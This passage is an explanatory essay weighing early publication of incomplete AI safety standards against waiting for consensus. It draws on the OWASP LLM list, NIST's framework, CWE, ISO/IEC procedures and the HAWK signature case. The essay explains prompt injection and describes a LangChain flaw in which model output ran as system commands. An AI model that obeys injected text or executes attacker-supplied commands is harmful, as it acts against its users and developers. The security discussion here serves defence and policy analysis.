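# Publishing incomplete AI safety standards early or waiting for consensus

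## What AI safety standards are and who issues them

AI safety standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements, methods or terms for building and running AI systems without causing harm. Some come from formal standards bodies, and others are voluntary guidance that companies treat as a standard. In both cases, the technology may change before the document is finished, and its writers have to decide how much they need to know before publishing.

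Prompt injection is a good example of the problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, defines it as an attack in which text that reaches a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. When companies began to build products on LLMs, their developers wanted to know how to stop it. Steve Wilson, who founded a widely used list of LLM security risks, told the security company ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, in 2023, people had only a general sense of how the models worked, and prompt injection looked comparable to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can mostly prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data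 apart. The comparison was wrong because an LLM takes in instructions and data through a single channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained, so defences can make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out.

A standards body that developers asked for advice in 2023 could publish what its experts believed at the time and correct it later, or wait until the experts agreed. Publishing early would have given developers something to work from, though part of it might have rested on a bad comparison. If the body had waited, developers would have kept building without its advice.

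AI agents now pose the same choice. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts towards a goal without constant human intervention. Experts disagree about how to secure agents. The leaders of Wilson's project advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to limit what it can access when that happens. But Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent with less freedom to act is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps.

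### The kinds of document

The list that Wilson founded is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the OWASP list), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. OWASP calls it a "standard awareness document". It ranks ten risks, with prompt injection at the top, and gives attack scenarios and countermeasures for each. It is meant for developers, data scientists and security specialists, including people new to the subject. The ranking helps a team decide what to worry about first, but it is not a test that a product can pass or fail.

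A risk framework addresses the organisation more than the software. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and applies to any sector and any use. Because the framework is so general, NIST also provides a Playbook of suggested actions and invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" as suit them.

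A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. Users work out what the framework's functions require there, given their legal duties, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A profile can also describe how an organisation gets from its present state to a target state, or cover one technology across many sectors, as NIST's profile for generative AI does.

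The non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weaknesses. CWE defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each weakness has a number, so that analysts and scanning tools at different companies can refer to the same flaw. Number 1427, the entry for prompt injection in CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the LLM fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. The entry describes the flaw in the product, while the OWASP list ranks the risk that the flaw creates. Analysts who investigate a reported vulnerability map it to a CWE entry to record the cause.

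Formal standards come from bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The most relevant here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly. Guidance standards use "should", according to the International Plain Language Federation's account of ISO's documents, while standards that set requirements use "shall". International standards have a special status in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

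A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, usually write these standards.

These documents also refer to one another. The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the AI RMF and CWE. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the appendix gives the exact version of each framework.

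### How the issuers decide

OWASP relies on volunteers. Wilson contributed the first version of the list, and anyone can propose changes through the project's public GitHub repository. Hundreds of practitioners help rank the risks, and until 2026 their judgement alone set the order. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. They gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, they did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' collective judgement. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. Many of the people and companies involved also sell security products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes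 the list, announced four new industry sponsors in September, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

At NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, staff write the text, the public comments on it, and the agency decides the final wording without a vote. Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF as a voluntary framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency asked for information in July 2021 and held a workshop that October. It published a concept paper in December and two drafts in 2022, and it took written comments and held a workshop on each draft. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, eighteen months after its first request for information.

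The agency has started work on AI agents in the same way. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. One reply, *Agent Security RFI*, warned that the field "lacks mature frameworks" for software that selects its own actions. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues have since summarized the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

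Anyone may propose a CWE entry, but MITRE's CWE team decides what goes in. According to CWE's *External Submissions Review Phases*, the submitter first sends a name, a short description and at least one reference. If the team accepts these, it asks for more than ten further fields, such as the likely consequences, possible mitigations and sample code. The team then checks each field, prepares the entry, assigns it a number and publishes it in the next version of the catalogue. CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* also lists an AI Working Group, open to anyone who asks to join, whose task is to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI. According to Alie Fordyce and Kate Farris, who described the process for Cisco, the group discusses submissions to settle whether they fall within the scope of an AI weakness.

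ISO and IEC work through national bodies. In ISO, each national body chooses whether to join a given technical committee, and whether to participate with a vote or observe and comment without one. Working group members draft the text as independent experts, and national bodies then comment and vote on it. CEN and CENELEC follow a similar pattern with European members. A national body must give technical reasons for voting against a draft and cannot attach conditions to a vote in favour. Standard Norge, the Norwegian body, adds a rule of good conduct in its training course *Opplæringstrinn II* that whoever approved a draft at the enquiry stage should also approve it in the final vote, unless the text has changed substantially.

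### What consensus means, and the steps of a formal standard

OWASP describes its list as a "broad consensus", and NIST (2025) calls the development of the AI RMF "consensus-driven". ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement" that meets two conditions, and the IEC's online vocabulary repeats this definition in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013). There must be no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned, and participants must have tried to take account of all parties' views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

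The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the current edition of the two bodies' joint procedures, leaves the committee's leaders to judge whether there is consensus. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the concerned interests maintains it in minuted meetings against the committee's position. The leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it, but sustained opposition is not a veto. Opponents who remain unhappy can appeal. If it is unclear whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to advance it. An ISO/IEC standard can therefore be published despite objections, provided that the committee has heard the objectors and there are few enough of them.

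The Directives divide the work into these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time and threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks by default; two-thirds in favour, and at least four or five members must commit experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | Until the experts reach consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on one or more committee drafts | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair judges consensus |
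| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks; same thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

At the default periods, the ballots and one round of committee comments take 38 weeks in total. Drafting takes additional time, as does answering comments, because committees must respond to every one. Some projects go faster, since a committee can skip the committee stage if its experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication.

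ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though its committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. Preliminary work on subjects still too immature for a target date does not count toward this limit and may last another 24 months. A slow project could therefore take about six years to reach its final vote without breaking a rule.

### Voluntary and binding use

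None of these documents, including ISO standards, is binding by itself. They become binding when a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract, so the same document can be optional for one company and mandatory for its competitor.

Text written for a voluntary document can also be used in a legal one. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a community-written guide to AI security that is now 384 pages long, has shaped both the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, according to its editors. Volunteers who contribute to such a guide may not know which kind of document their text will end up in.

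An error does more harm once the text is binding. Suppose a guide had accepted the comparison with SQL injection and told developers that careful handling of input would stop prompt injection. A developer who followed the guide voluntarily could drop the advice as soon as an attack got through. A supplier whose contract required the same measure would have to keep using it until the customer agreed to an amendment. If the measure were in a harmonised standard, a company could keep its presumption of compliance while its product stayed open to attack, until the standards body revised the text or the Commission withdrew the standard's citation.

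## The case for publishing early and revising

Wilson wrote version 0.1 of the OWASP list alone, over one weekend in the spring of 2023, because he could find no comprehensive guide to LLM vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, the project had more than 400 members by the time it released version 1.0 that August. Wilson said in The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release* that a first version would normally have taken a year, but by then "the world won't look like it looked when we started", so the group gave itself a couple of months.

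Wilson was talking about security guidance, but Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want standards bodies to speed up their work on AI as a whole, starting with agents. Google's charitable arm paid for their report, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that the process for creating formal standards "needs to be much faster". Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* that officials in Singapore have also called for earlier standard-setting.

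### Rough consensus and running code

Faveri and colleagues take their model from the early internet. In the 1980s, ISO and IEC were developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards to let computers from different manufacturers communicate. Other engineers were building TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses. In *Running Code*, Huston (2021) recalls that the OSI committees settled disagreements by compromise, and once put two incompatible technologies into one standard. Many governments told their agencies to buy OSI products, while suppliers helped the same agencies write excuses for buying TCP/IP instead. TCP/IP already worked, and the software cost almost nothing. By the early 1990s, the OSI effort had collapsed.

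In July 1992, Dave Clark of MIT told a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, that its members believed in "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains both halves of the maxim. A group has rough consensus when it has properly considered each objection and either answered it or judged it not serious enough to stop the work, even if the objector still disagrees. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one stubborn person block everything. But the chair cannot dismiss an objection just because most people in the room do. "Running code" means that working products count for more than theoretical designs.

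"Rough consensus", the first half of Clark's slogan, is close to the ISO/IEC definition of consensus. The second half, "running code", differs more, because the IETF wanted to know whether a design worked before calling it finished. Clark was less one-sided than his slogan. His slides, reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, list both a quick process, to "keep up with reality", and a slow one, to "leave time to think".

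### Delay leaves people without guidance

Companies are deploying AI systems now and will not wait for a standard. Experts already know how to prevent some of the resulting harm. A standards body that holds back this knowledge until it has worked out the rest therefore leaves people exposed to harm it could have helped them avoid.

In IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025), Scott Clinton, who chairs the OWASP GenAI Security Project, described the pressure from company boards: "We've got to do AI now. So, you have to secure it now." When a technology such as agents appears, his group publishes its initial impressions of the risks and then revises them.

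Gavin Klondike, who worked on the first two entries in the 2023 list, gave the podcast an example of what experts already knew. LangChain, a library for connecting LLMs to other software, passed a model's output straight to a program that ran it as code. An attacker could ask the model to write system commands, and the program would run them. Klondike's remedy, which didn't require a settled theory of LLMs, was to treat the model like any other user of the system, by filtering its output and giving it no access that the person using it lacks.

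The argument assumes that partial guidance is better than none, and security engineers have reason to doubt it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how their field slowed down after people found flaws, some with serious consequences, in systems and cryptographic designs that engineers had developed too quickly and examined too little. The OWASP list also began in a hurry. In his O'Reilly book, which includes the chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson admits that his first list was "primarily machine generated".

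Defenders of the list can answer that its contributors chose the ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0 from more than 45 proposals. They can also point out that relying on a broken cipher exposes people, whereas a list that omits a risk leaves its readers no worse off unless they assume it is complete. It is therefore fairly safe to publish early guidance that recommends extra precautions, and much less safe to publish early guidance on which precautions are enough.

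### Some gaps in knowledge close only through use

Some faults in a standard appear only when people try to apply it, so experts cannot find every fault by discussion, however long they discuss it. To find the rest, a standards body has to publish a version that people can use and then listen to their feedback.

NIST calls its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) a "living document" and expects lessons from its use to shape later versions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research on the internal workings of neural networks. It responds to the objection that the field is too young for standards by arguing that imperfect early attempts will "surface areas of disagreement" and show what people need in practice.

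Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how they and others wrote a standard for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models and datasets in a product. From 2022 they showed drafts at conferences and to other working groups. After a question at a panel in Vancouver about how software would search the energy-use field, they replaced its free text with structured data. Discussions in Japan led them to merge separate records of where models and data came from. Practitioners also objected to drafts that tried to capture every detail, since most organisations do not keep such information. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36, leaving some of the more ambitious ones for later versions. This incomplete standard was probably better than a complete one would have been, as well as quicker to write.

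Most of this feedback, however, came before the group published its final text. It shows the value of letting outsiders see a draft, which a standards body can do without telling anyone to rely on it. A difference between the internet and AI safety also weakens the comparison with running code. Engineers could see that a networking specification had failed when two programs could not exchange data, but a company that follows a list of risks and suffers no attack cannot tell whether the list protected it.

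Advocates of early publication can reply that some facts about the bill of materials emerged only after its release. A team at a large multinational software company tried to fill in the fields automatically for models obtained from others, and managed to fill in 40% of the fields. The standard's writers are now working on better automation. But the team learned how easy the standard is to use, not whether it makes anyone safer. Evidence on safety is harder to get, because it depends on people noticing failures and reporting them.

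### Vendors fill the space that public bodies leave

Lawmakers and customers ask for evidence that AI systems are safe. If no public document specifies what counts as evidence, the companies that build the systems will decide, and they have an interest in being lenient. On this view, a public standard is better than a private one even if it is still rough.

Ignacio Cofone makes this case about AI law in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. When a law requires a system to be accurate but no standard defines how accurate, the provider writes down its own interpretation, and the first court to hear a dispute is likely to refer to it. Cofone sees this happening under the EU's AI Act, whose harmonised standards are late, and in US employment law. The federal guidelines on fair hiring tests date from 1978 and deal with paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, so companies using AI hiring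 tools work out for themselves what the law requires. In the worst of his examples, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefits fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the authority forced it to correct the system before the harm had built up.

AI executives have proposed that governments share some oversight with them through a common framework for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*.

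Publishing early does not keep vendors out of the process, though. Security companies sponsor the OWASP project, and Cofone notes that industry members of standards working groups have reasons to keep the wording loose. Loose wording would not solve the original problem. Cofone judges a standard by whether a regulator can use it to assess a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The AI RMF would probably fail this test, since organisations decide for themselves how much of it to apply.

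The best reply is that outsiders can read a public draft and object to it, whereas they may never see a company's internal checklist. But voluntary standards do not guarantee this advantage. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the public may learn little about how such standards are made or whether companies follow them. The argument from vendor influence therefore supports publishing a standard early only if it is specific and drafted openly.

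### A long process can describe last year's technology

Specific text also goes out of date sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of insurance for AI agents, describes the dilemma of either revising a standard's detailed requirements as fast as the technology changes or keeping them abstract and giving users and auditors little guidance.

AI capabilities change noticeably every few months, but Rajbahadur and colleagues put the usual time for an ISO/IEC standard at 24 to 36 months, and for one from the engineering association IEEE at 18 to 48. A committee that waits for full agreement may therefore finish a careful standard for systems that people no longer build. Even in the short time Wilson's group spent drafting, the technology changed. OpenAI released the official version of its plugin system, which lets ChatGPT use other companies' services. People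 soon found ways to exploit plugins, and the group added them to its list. NIST has received repeated requests for faster AI standards that are still rigorous, and now writes preliminary "zero drafts" for formal bodies to develop.

One objection is that early text also goes out of date, and has had less scrutiny. The working group for the bill of materials formed in 2021 and shared its drafts freely, but did not release the standard until April 2024. By then, companies had begun to build software on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the standard's writers now call an update urgent. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews about international standards bodies, concludes that these bodies should leave the newest technology to others and concentrate on well-established issues.

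Supporters of early publication reply that an outdated standard does limited damage if its issuer can replace it quickly. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose AI standards made of separate, versioned modules, so that they can change with the technology. Faveri and colleagues describe the problems caused by rigid specifications under INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive on sharing geographical data. The specifications were detailed and written for datasets that rarely changed, so when the Netherlands wanted to monitor air quality as it varied, it had to build expensive extra software to connect its data to them. Publishing the specifications earlier would not have helped. Faveri and colleagues warn that "speed alone is insufficient", and want standards bodies to test and update what they publish.

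### Whether revision happens and readers notice

The case for publishing early depends on whether later versions respond to what users have learned, but a document can also be revised for unrelated reasons. NIST says it is revising the AI RMF. The specific changes it mentions come from the White House, which told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

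The IETF's record is also less encouraging than its maxim. Its standards begin as Proposed Standards, which the IETF may still change or withdraw after more experience. The final stage, Internet Standard, requires substantial evidence of successful use. In 2021, Huston counted 4,832 documents on this track, of which 79% were still at the first stage and 2.5% had reached the last. These figures do not prove that the texts went uncorrected, because the IETF can revise a specification by issuing a new document at the same stage. Huston suggests that writers see little reason to seek the higher status when the industry treats a Proposed Standard as good enough. If so, most readers ignore a label meant to show how far they should trust the text.

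Huston reports that certain makers of software for the internet's domain name system refuse to implement drafts, and start writing code only when the IETF publishes a Proposed Standard. This supports publishing early, because nobody can find a draft's faults through use until someone implements it. Other organizations use early versions, as the US Department of Health and Human Services did in July 2023 when it cited version 0.5 of the OWASP list in a security advisory for the health sector. The project replaced that version within weeks.

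## The case for waiting for consensus

People who would rather wait worry mainly that readers will start to rely on a text before its writers have finished checking it. For example, the health department used a version of the OWASP list that was soon replaced.

NIST often publishes drafts, but *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST, 2024) warns that a standard written ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". NIST sorts topics by readiness. It considers terminology, risk management and some testing methods ready for standards, while measuring the energy use of AI models needs more scientific work first, and techniques for explaining a model's outputs need much more. Even within the ready topics, NIST holds back some parts, including red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and measuring whether safeguards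 work. ANSI (2024), responding to the draft plan on behalf of the US standards community, drew attention to the same division. NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with only minor editorial changes (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

Industry groups agree. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, told NIST in May 2024 that standards bodies "should not get ahead of the science". Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association about a NIST draft on the misuse of AI models, said that "quality is more important than speed".

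### The science of AI evaluation is immature

A standard that requires companies to keep a risk below some level is useful only if they can measure the risk, and many researchers doubt that they can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists three common weaknesses in benchmarks and audits. A score may reflect skill at taking tests instead of the ability being tested. It may not carry over to real use. And a test of something abstract, such as deception, may measure something else.

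*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls the typical safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Researchers turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. After either step, the result may no longer reflect what they wanted to measure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens the whole field to a "wild-west" because evaluators' methods differ too much for their results to be compared.

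Even a good test may not support the rule that people want to base on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes evaluation as an immature science, or even an "art". It gives the example that a model that cannot do the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols" when they evaluate them, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that experts do not yet generally agree on any biosecurity evaluation.

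This is good evidence that a standard with pass marks would be premature, but weaker evidence against publishing anything at all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* blames the lack of standardisation for results that nobody can compare. The science may mature very slowly if every laboratory tests in its own way, so even a mediocre common protocol might help.

NIST has since acted on something like this view. In early 2026, it asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, and called its contents "preliminary best practices". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. This avoids locking in a bad test, but if every organisation designs its own, the results may stay as hard to compare as before. Early publishers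 would need to show that evaluators who follow shared guidance get results that are more comparable or that better predict how a system behaves in use.

### A wrong rule sends effort to the wrong risk

Companies follow guidance when they spend their safety budgets, so guidance that focuses on the wrong thing can draw money and attention away from a more serious risk.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of tasks that a system completes, and NIST's draft also concentrated on capability. But two AI agents with the same accuracy can behave differently. One may always fail at the same tasks, so its developers know what to fix, while the other may fail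 at different tasks each time, so nobody can plan around its failures. A badly formatted answer and a deleted company database also each count as one failure. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Guidance that focuses mainly on accuracy would encourage developers to keep working on accuracy, which is already improving.

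SIIA (2024), the trade association that Abbate and Lekas write for, had a similar worry about the draft of NIST's profile for generative AI. The draft recommended many actions on content provenance, which means recording where a text or image came from and whether AI made or altered it. SIIA thought the technology needed more time before NIST endorsed "any one, imperfect approach" over better ones. Abbate and Lekas also thought the misuse draft could do direct harm by recommending that developers disclose detailed information about their safeguards, which attackers could use to get past them.

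Other critics worried more about what a draft left out. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised NIST for drafting AI 800-2 but asked it to strengthen and expand the text. According to EPIC (2026), one of the signatories, the 18 organisations behind the letter wanted explicit civil rights requirements and benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending.

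All of these critics found the faults by reading a public draft, which is what early publishers hope will happen. Few asked NIST to stop. The Princeton researchers called the draft "a solid foundation" and wanted it to cover reliability as well. Reaching consensus could also take a very long time when a trade association wants fewer mandatory-sounding actions and civil rights groups want more. But these points support early publishing only if the issuer corrects the text before many people rely on it, and only the revision record can show whether issuers do.

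### Compliance can pass for safety

According to SIIA, the draft generative AI profile marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", the minimum an organisation should do. A company could complete all of them and still miss the one danger that matters for its product, and its customers could take the finished checklist as proof of safety. Some actions called for outside audits, but SIIA pointed out that auditors had no agreed tools or methods.

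The same problem affects test scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits cannot assure anyone that a system will work in different domains or for different groups of users. The Princeton researchers give the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough when a person checks its work but not nearly good enough to act alone. A company that reports only the 90% figure may therefore mislead a buyer, even though the figure is accurate.

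Abbate and Lekas fear that a recommendation nobody can yet carry out could end up in a regulation, because lawmakers often treat NIST's advice as a baseline. They suggest that NIST use the label "aspirational" for any advice that depends on future research.

That suggestion suits early publishers because it lets them issue the text now and warn readers about its weak parts. But the internet industry seems to ignore the IETF's provisional label, so early publishers need evidence that readers of AI guidance pay more attention to such warnings. They need less evidence to argue that a text that took years to agree on can also give false assurance, and that people may trust it more. Committees can reach agreement by making the wording vaguer, and a company can comply with vague wording while doing very little.

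### Agreement brings legitimacy and uptake

Most AI standards are voluntary, so they achieve nothing unless organisations choose to use them. In its plan, NIST argues that organisations will adopt standards that they can implement and that they believe favour no country or technical solution. It expects an open, consensus-based process to produce such standards, because the people who must apply them, or live with their effects, will have helped to write them. A small group writing quickly may leave out poorer countries, for example, which NIST says are especially vulnerable to some risks, such as job disruption and AI-enabled crime.

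A company that helped write a standard has had its chance to object, so it will find the result harder to dismiss. Business Roundtable argues that consultation also builds goodwill, which makes later problems easier to settle.

The failure of the formally agreed OSI standards and the reputation of the AI RMF both count against a strong version of this argument. NIST took no vote on the framework, yet Business Roundtable calls it "a strong example of a successful, collaborative process" and SIIA calls it a "cornerstone" of AI risk management. But NIST did consult widely, so the framework's reputation shows that a text can win support without formal consensus, not without consultation. Praise from trade associations is also poor evidence of uptake. Early publishers need to show that organisations use such documents and change what they do as a result.

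### The costs of revision and the advantage of the drafter

Each time a standard changes, someone at each company using it has to read the new version, find the changes, and update the company's procedures and perhaps its contracts. A large company can give this work to its compliance staff, but at a small one it may fall to the engineer who builds the product. SIIA asked NIST to consider whether some of its "foundational" actions would burden small and medium-sized firms out of proportion to their benefit. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST in 2026 that its guidance on agents would lock out small developers if it assumed that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies.

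Both groups were complaining about how much the guidance demands, though, and a standard that took ten years to write could demand just as much. The claim that frequent revision hurts small firms most is plausible but needs figures on what an update costs them. Free guidance may also benefit small firms more, because they are the least able to hire their own experts, and they can ignore the parts of a voluntary document that don't fit.

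A first draft also gives its writers an advantage. They choose the categories and rank the risks, and later contributors mostly propose changes to what is already there. Wilson had this advantage with the OWASP list. Writers who sell security products may describe the problem in a way that suits those products, even without meaning to. A formal committee at least makes them persuade others before publication.

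But a long process favours people who have the resources to stay in it. Business Roundtable, which told standards bodies not to get ahead of the science, wrote in the same letter that industry "must continue to play a leading role". It urged caution to preserve "the capacity for innovation", which is a commercial interest as well as a scientific concern. Public drafts can bring in a wider group. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on NIST's draft generative AI profile, but so did small AI safety organisations, universities, civil rights groups and private individuals. NIST's list of commenters doesn't show who had influence, and finding out would require comparing what each of them asked for with what NIST changed.

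### HAWK: a weakness found before adoption

Cryptographers have long made candidates wait, and the recent case of HAWK shows what waiting can achieve. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Its security depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with very many dimensions. An attacker would have to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways, which mathematicians believed to be very hard. HAWK was also fast, and its signatures were only 555 bytes long.

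The designers of the HAWK signature scheme presented it at a conference in December 2022, and it later entered a NIST competition for new signature standards (Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). A NIST official encouraged researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). On 14 May 2026, NIST moved HAWK and eight other schemes into a third round, which it expected to last about two more years (NIST, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). NIST liked HAWK's performance but asked for further analysis of its security assumptions.

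The first serious alarm was false. On 25 June, four researchers published a paper arguing that an attacker could probably recover HAWK's secret keys quickly if certain mathematical assumptions held. Saarinen used AI models to turn the paper into a working program. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a very small version of the problem, and in none of 51 after Saarinen doubled the dimension. One of the paper's assumptions was wrong, and Saarinen published this finding ten days after the paper appeared.

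The real attack became public on 28 July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that greatly shortens the search for a key. The attack took about 60 hours to find and verify, and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove most of its efficiency advantage. Anthropic had told the designers in June. They withdrew HAWK the day after the attack became public (NIST, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*), and no product had to change.

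People who favour waiting can fairly cite HAWK as an example. It had a real chance of becoming a standard, according to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. If NIST had adopted it at that point, companies might have built it into their products and then had to remove it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, welcomed the extra time. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he said that with "the pressure of standardisation" gone, the team could study the ideas properly.

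Advocates of early publication can also cite HAWK, because its design stayed public while NIST delayed recommending its use. Ducas counted three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and a human researcher reached results similar to the model's later the same week. All of this work was possible because the designers had published HAWK. A private committee that waited for its own experts to agree might well have approved the scheme, since two years of expert review had not exposed the weakness.

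NIST could also wait because it had already approved other signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) describes any winner of the competition as an addition to them. A developer who needs to secure an AI agent today has no comparable finished standard to use.

### How an algorithm differs from a list of risks

Running code can settle an argument about an algorithm's security. Anyone can run Anthropic's code and see it recover keys from a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. Saarinen's program exposed the mistaken attack in much the same way. No experiment can show so clearly that a list of AI risks ranks prompt injection too high, or that it omits a risk that will matter next year.

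Cryptographers also learn more from waiting than AI safety researchers do. An algorithm stays the same while people attack it, so each year it survives gives cryptographers more reason to trust it. NIST adopted the AES cipher in 2001, and after a quarter of a century researchers can still break only weakened versions of it. AI systems, however, change from year to year, so a list of their risks that nobody has faulted for two years may describe systems that people have stopped using.

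A mistake can also do more harm in a signature scheme than in the OWASP list. One mathematical weakness can ruin a whole scheme, and replacing the scheme is hard because every computer that signs or checks messages must switch. If one of the ten entries on the OWASP list is wrong, the other nine may still help, and readers can move to a new edition whenever they like.

HAWK is therefore a poor guide to whether OWASP should hold back its list, but it is more relevant to evaluation standards with pass marks, especially if laws or contracts depend on them. Like a signature scheme, such a standard would be hard to replace once many people relied on it. Its errors could also go unnoticed for longer, because nobody could expose them by running a program for a few hours.

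## The middle position, and what the disagreement turns on

A standards body can also publish early but mark the document as provisional and limit its use, for example by setting an expiry date, asking people not to cite it, or saying who should try it. Developers then get something to work from, and the body can still correct its mistakes before laws and contracts depend on them. CWE does this on a small scale when it warns analysts against mapping vulnerabilities to certain entries.

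Bodies that write other technical standards have used such compromises for years, and their experience shows which limits readers respect.

### Provisional documents at ISO and IEC

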